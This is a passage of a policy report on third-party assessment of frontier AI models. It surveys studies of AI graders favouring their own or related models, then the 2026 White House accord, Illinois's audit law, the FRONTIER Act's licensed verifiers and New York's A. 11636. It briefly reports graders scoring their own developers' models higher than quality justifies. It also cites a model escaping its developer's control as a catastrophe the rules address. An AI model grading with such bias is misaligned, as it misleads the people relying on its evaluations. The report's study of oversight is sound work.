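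Several studies have tried to measure favouritism in AI graders. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared the scores of nine AI graders with human judgements of more than 5,000 answers. It used the human judgements to account for quality, so a grader counted as biased only if it scored its own answers higher than their quality justified. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did this, and both also favoured other models from their own developer.

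An AI model used as a grader can favour models that have learned from it. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li and colleagues trained small models on text that a larger model had written, then had the larger model judge them against others. It tended to prefer the ones trained on its own text. If a vendor trains its product on text from a developer's model and then hires an assessor that grades with the same developer's model, the scores could be biased even if the assessor has no financial tie to the vendor.

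Some apparent favouritism is justified, since a strong model often writes the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) used questions with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers were right. Models were still prone to choose their own answers when those were wrong, though having them reason at length before deciding reduced this error.

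*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises another doubt about measurements of self-preference. A grader that cannot solve a problem may choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. The study therefore compared how often graders chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose other models' wrong answers. Only about half of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

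Even a small bias can change a ranking. Suppose two models are equally good, but a grader chooses its own developer's model in 55 per cent of 1,000 comparisons instead of 50 per cent. The usual margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, so the result would look like a real difference in quality. Running 10,000 comparisons would make this false result look more certain.

Using an AI grader from another company helps, though it may share the first grader's blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI graders favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. Anthropic used several graders when it tested models for political even-handedness in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading, and Anthropic repeated part of it with OpenAI's GPT-5, which agreed with Claude 92 per cent of the time. Claude scored Google's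 and xAI's best models slightly higher than Anthropic's own. Human graders agreed with one another less often, about 85 per cent of the time, so a human check would need several people for each answer.

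## The White House accord and the bills on outside assessment

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce assess frontier models on terms that the developers can decline to renew. In 2026, American politicians tried to make outside assessment less dependent on the developers' goodwill. Illinois passed a law requiring outside assessment, members of Congress proposed licensing the assessors, and six companies promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors.

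### What six companies promised

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. A company first sets up controls to monitor its models during training and use. An internal team then checks the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

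The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* therefore describes the American approach as self-regulation.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

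Under this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works. But the company might also ask the auditor to help write the standards, which would create a self-review threat before the first audit began.

Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before an assessment begins, and outside checks on the assessors. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from such rules.

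Her criticism is still correct, and the December deadlines did not address it. OpenAI could perhaps count its existing agreement with METR, which takes no payment from developers. Anthropic could appoint PwC, which installs Claude for clients and helps Anthropic's finance office. A critic could say that PwC was not independent, but the accord does not define independence.

### The first compulsory audits

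Illinois has gone further than the White House. Its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that makes large frontier developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may be hard to apply because AI auditors have not yet agreed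 on any.

### Two assessments under the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, private assessors licensed by the government, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would audit whether developers had complied with the law and assess whether their safety measures were adequate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would restrict state laws for three years, which could delay audits like those in Illinois.

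In July the two representatives turned the part on frontier models into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. The bill separates auditing from assessment. A third-party auditor checks each year whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, while an IVO assesses whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough.

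Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The auditor would check that the developer ran the tests before release. The IVO would assess whether the tests could detect a dangerous model. If they could not, the developer could pass the audit but fail the IVO's assessment.

The annual audit would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over that period would also need an IVO. The IVO would have to examine models that a developer uses only internally.

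The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

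### The standard an IVO would apply

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model, for example, helps to make a weapon or escapes its developer's control.

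This definition leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and that the disaster people fear would cost $1 trillion. Benefits and risk balance when the yearly chance of disaster is

$50 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 5 per cent.

An IVO that puts the chance at 2 per cent would pass the model, and one that puts it at 10 per cent would fail it. Nobody has a record of past disasters to calculate the right figure from. Choosing a figure resembles the rating agencies' choice of a correlation assumption for mortgage securities. An IVO could also pass a model by raising its estimate of the benefits, and its main source of information about the benefits would be the developer.

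The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the IVOs, could reduce this freedom by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Licence applicants would also have to submit their methods for approval. But two IVOs with different approved methods could disagree about the same model, and the developer could hire the one whose methods suited it.

### Reports, repeat checks and the loss of a licence

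The bill would stop a developer from suppressing an IVO's report by requiring the IVO to send reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. METR's assessment of Anthropic had no such rule. The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days and describe and justify what it left out. If federal or participating state officials thought the developer had removed too much, the Under Secretary could inspect the full report and decide whether the redactions were excessive. That review would help with cases like Anthropic's heavy redaction of METR's report.

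The annual auditor would report to the developer first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An IVO would have good reason to write down the faults it found. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that a model the IVO had verified did not meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out. However, this exception might lead IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, and the serious ones could get lost in a long report.

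The Under Secretary could order further assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the bill does not require a minimum number, so an under secretary with a small staff might order very few.

Some self-review would remain. When an IVO recommended a correction, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether it considered the response adequate. The IVO would be judging a remedy it had suggested, which is a weaker conflict than judging one it had built. American rules allow company auditors to do something similar but prohibit credit rating agencies from doing so.

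An IVO's findings could also have much more serious consequences for a developer than a poor impact ratio has for a New York employer. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A developer facing suspension would have a strong reason to pressure the assessor.

### New York's bill

New York State already regulates frontier developers, and on 29 July 2026 a member of the state assembly proposed adding outside verification. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would require an annual report on whether a large frontier developer had followed its framework. The assembly sent the bill to its science and technology committee. If the bill does not pass before the two-year legislative term ends at the close of 2026, a sponsor would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

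The verifier would also check whether what the developer told the public and officials about catastrophic risk was inconsistent with its findings. Comparisons like the one METR made between the two versions of Anthropic's August report would become a regular duty.

The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary, and the developer would have to link to it from its website. Officials could read the full report on request, but the public could not obtain it under the state's freedom of information law.

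Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier outside its own corporate group, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029, it would have to choose one accredited by a state office. The ban on financial stakes applies only to the earlier period, so the office would need to write its own ban into the accreditation rules. It could also bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs with frontier developers for a time after they leave. That would address cases like the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, handles such cases only through disclosure.

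### May the assessor sell anything else?

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: annual auditor | FRONTIER Act: IVO | New York's A. 11636 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The company | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, from accredited verifiers after 2028 |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company | The developer, whatever the result | Presumably the developer | The developer, whatever the result |
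| May the assessor sell the developer other services? | Not addressed | No express ban | Depends on future regulations | No express ban; future rules may add one |
| Who licenses the assessor? | Nobody | Nobody | The Under Secretary | Nobody until 2029, then a state office |
| Who sees the report? | The board committee | The developer first, then the government; the public sees a redacted copy | The government and the developer together; the public sees a redacted copy | The developer, and officials on request; the public sees a summary |
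| Who is liable if the assessment is wrong? | No special rule | No special rule | The IVO, but only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury in a catastrophe | No special rule |

None of the provisions in the table expressly bans an assessor from selling consulting or installation work alongside the assessment. New York City's bias audit law, Sarbanes-Oxley and the EU AI Act each have some version of that ban. The new American texts mostly use the terms "financial interest" or "financial stake" instead.

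The FRONTIER Act does not define "financial interest". In the ethics rules for accountants, the term usually means something like shares or a loan, while other rules deal with consulting contracts and joint ventures. This narrower meaning seems more likely in the bill than a broader one that might include consulting contracts. If every payment from the developer counted as a financial interest, the audit fee itself would disqualify the auditor, and the bill expressly allows that fee.

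Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic makes it a useful test of the FRONTIER Act's ban. If neither company owns shares in the other and Accenture earns its installation fees from companies that adopt Claude, the ban would apparently let Accenture perform Anthropic's annual audit. Accenture would have to include in the report its procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any conflicts of the staff involved. The SEC's judge suspended Ernst & Young from taking new audit clients over a similar relationship with PeopleSoft.

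Accenture would find it harder to get a licence as an IVO, because an applicant must demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", a much wider test than independence from one developer. IVOs would also have to disclose their funding sources and revenue and check the independence of their own staff and leaders. The same conflict-of-interest rules would apply to subcontractors, so an IVO could not avoid them by passing the work to a firm with close ties to the developer.

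Read literally, though, the wider test would exclude almost every assessor. A specialist that assesses only frontier developers depends on the industry for all its revenue, unless donors support it. A large accounting firm earns only a small share of its revenue from AI developers, but it may earn a great deal by installing their models for others. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write regulations for both cases. The regulations could ban bundling or allow it with disclosure.

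### Proposals without licences

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording that overrode some state laws.

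A careless evaluator would have less to fear if it had no licence to lose. Anthropic has an obvious interest in lighter rules because it would be one of the companies assessed. But a licensing system can exclude small nonprofits that cannot afford to do the paperwork, including some of the most experienced evaluators.

California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. A public register makes it easier to find an auditor or complain about one, but enrolment alone does not show that the auditor is competent or independent.

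Europe relies on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Tech Policy Press notes that the code specifies when developers need independent assessments. The code published in 2025 makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

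interface, a European think tank, wants the EU and its member states to help create an assessment market through grants and competitions. It also suggests that they expand public evaluation bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Does immunity remove the reason to be honest?

The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO from claims for losses caused by a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

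This seems to undermine the common argument that private assessors can be trusted because they fear lawsuits. How much this matters depends on the alternatives. The example below uses the earlier incentive formula but divides the cost of exposure into damages and the loss of the licence, because victims can sue only after a disaster, while the government can revoke a licence without waiting for one.

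Suppose an IVO has $20 million of future business with a developer and a 20 per cent chance of losing it after a bad report. The expected cost of reporting candidly is then $4 million. If the IVO softens the report instead, the government has a 5 per cent chance of finding out, and the IVO would lose its licence, which would cost it $40 million. If victims could sue for negligence, they would have a 1 per cent chance of winning $60 million, the most the IVO could pay.

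| | With ordinary liability | With immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages | $0.6 million | $0 |
| Expected loss from losing the licence | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total expected loss from softening | $2.6 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss from candour | $4 million | $4 million |

The IVO profits from softening in both columns. If repeat assessments raised the government's chance of discovery from 5 to 12 per cent, the expected cost of losing the licence would be $4.8 million, and softening would no longer be profitable even with immunity. Liability deters little in this example because disasters are rare and the IVO cannot pay for most of the damage. The result would change if victims had a much better chance of winning, or if an insurer that covered the IVO's liability checked its work.

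Experience with other assessors gives mixed support to the argument for liability. The threat of lawsuits did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, and rating agencies avoided liability as experts by refusing to let bond issuers quote their ratings. Independent verification organizations might likewise refuse to assess the most dangerous models without some protection from liability, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them.

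The bill also protects IVOs from liability for some deliberate lies. If an IVO knowingly signed a false report and the model then carried out a cyberattack that caused $3 billion of damage but injured nobody, the owners of the damaged property could not recover anything from the IVO, because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but the fines in that section, which reach $1 million a day, apply to developers. The IVO could lose its licence, and lying to a federal agency may also be a crime. Adding an exception for deliberate lies that cause property damage would not reduce the protection for honest assessors.

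Revoking a licence may also be harder than the bill suggests. If there were only two IVOs, closing one would leave every developer dependent on the other, so an under secretary might hesitate to make a finding that required revocation.

California's SB 813 would have let AI developers choose to be certified by an IVO in return for protection from certain kinds of liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The bill did not fully advance in 2025, and its supporters planned to introduce a refined version in 2026. Protecting developers in this way could put more pressure on the assessor than the FRONTIER Act's immunity, because a favourable certificate would save the assessor's client money in court.

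### The case for a licensed market

Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs and backed SB 813, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. A Fathom employee writes in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that he and his colleagues developed the IVO model. He argues that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. The FRONTIER Act gives licensed outsiders a legal right to see records and interview staff, which would be a clear improvement.

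*The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that licensing assessors is more flexible than writing technical standards into law. A law that specified today's tests could be out of date within a year. An IVO could replace those tests sooner, and it would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* compares IVOs with company auditors and with Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products such as toasters. It credits shared accounting standards, licensed accountants, the PCAOB and Sarbanes-Oxley with making company accounts trustworthy. The history of auditing only partly supports this argument, because Andersen's accountants already had licences and shared standards when Enron collapsed. Congress responded by adding a public inspector and banning auditors from selling many consulting services to the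 companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act has a public supervisor but no express ban on consulting.

Competition among assessors could also make assessments worse if developers choose who assesses them, though the evidence from credit ratings is disputed. IVOs would send their reports to the government as soon as they were ready, so a developer could not commission three reports and publish only the most favorable. It could still start by choosing the IVO with the most lenient reputation.

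### Too few customers for a market

The small number of developers may be a bigger problem than the number of assessors. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different proposal, reviewers question whether it is wise to build a private assessment market from scratch for roughly five frontier companies. They suggest that the government might be able to assess them faster.

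A simple calculation supports their doubt. If one IVO assessed five developers that paid equal fees, each developer would supply 20 per cent of the IVO's revenue, which is above the limits of 10 or 15 per cent that other fields often use. If several IVOs divided those developers among them, each IVO would depend even more on its clients. To meet a 15 per cent limit, an IVO would need either at least seven clients paying equal fees or other income, most obviously from consulting for companies that use AI.

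A public assessor would not depend on fees, but it would need enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. In the proposal the Institute reviewed, a government centre would evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if the centre missed its deadline. A shortage of staff could also weaken the Under Secretary's supervision of IVOs.

To address some of these problems, the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry, and to recommend changes to protect that independence. Congress would therefore learn if IVOs had lost their independence, but it would not have to act, and the SEC's study of assigning rating agencies led to no change.

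The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but adds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend and that experts disagree about the main risks. An IVO with no conflicts of interest could therefore approve a dangerous model because its tests were poor. The developer could then cite the government-licensed assessor's approval when someone questioned the model's safety.

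In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but objects that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. If an auditor arrives in November to check whether a developer tested a model before its March release, a log that the developer's systems created automatically in March would be good evidence, but a summary that its staff wrote in October would mostly show what they wanted the auditor to believe.
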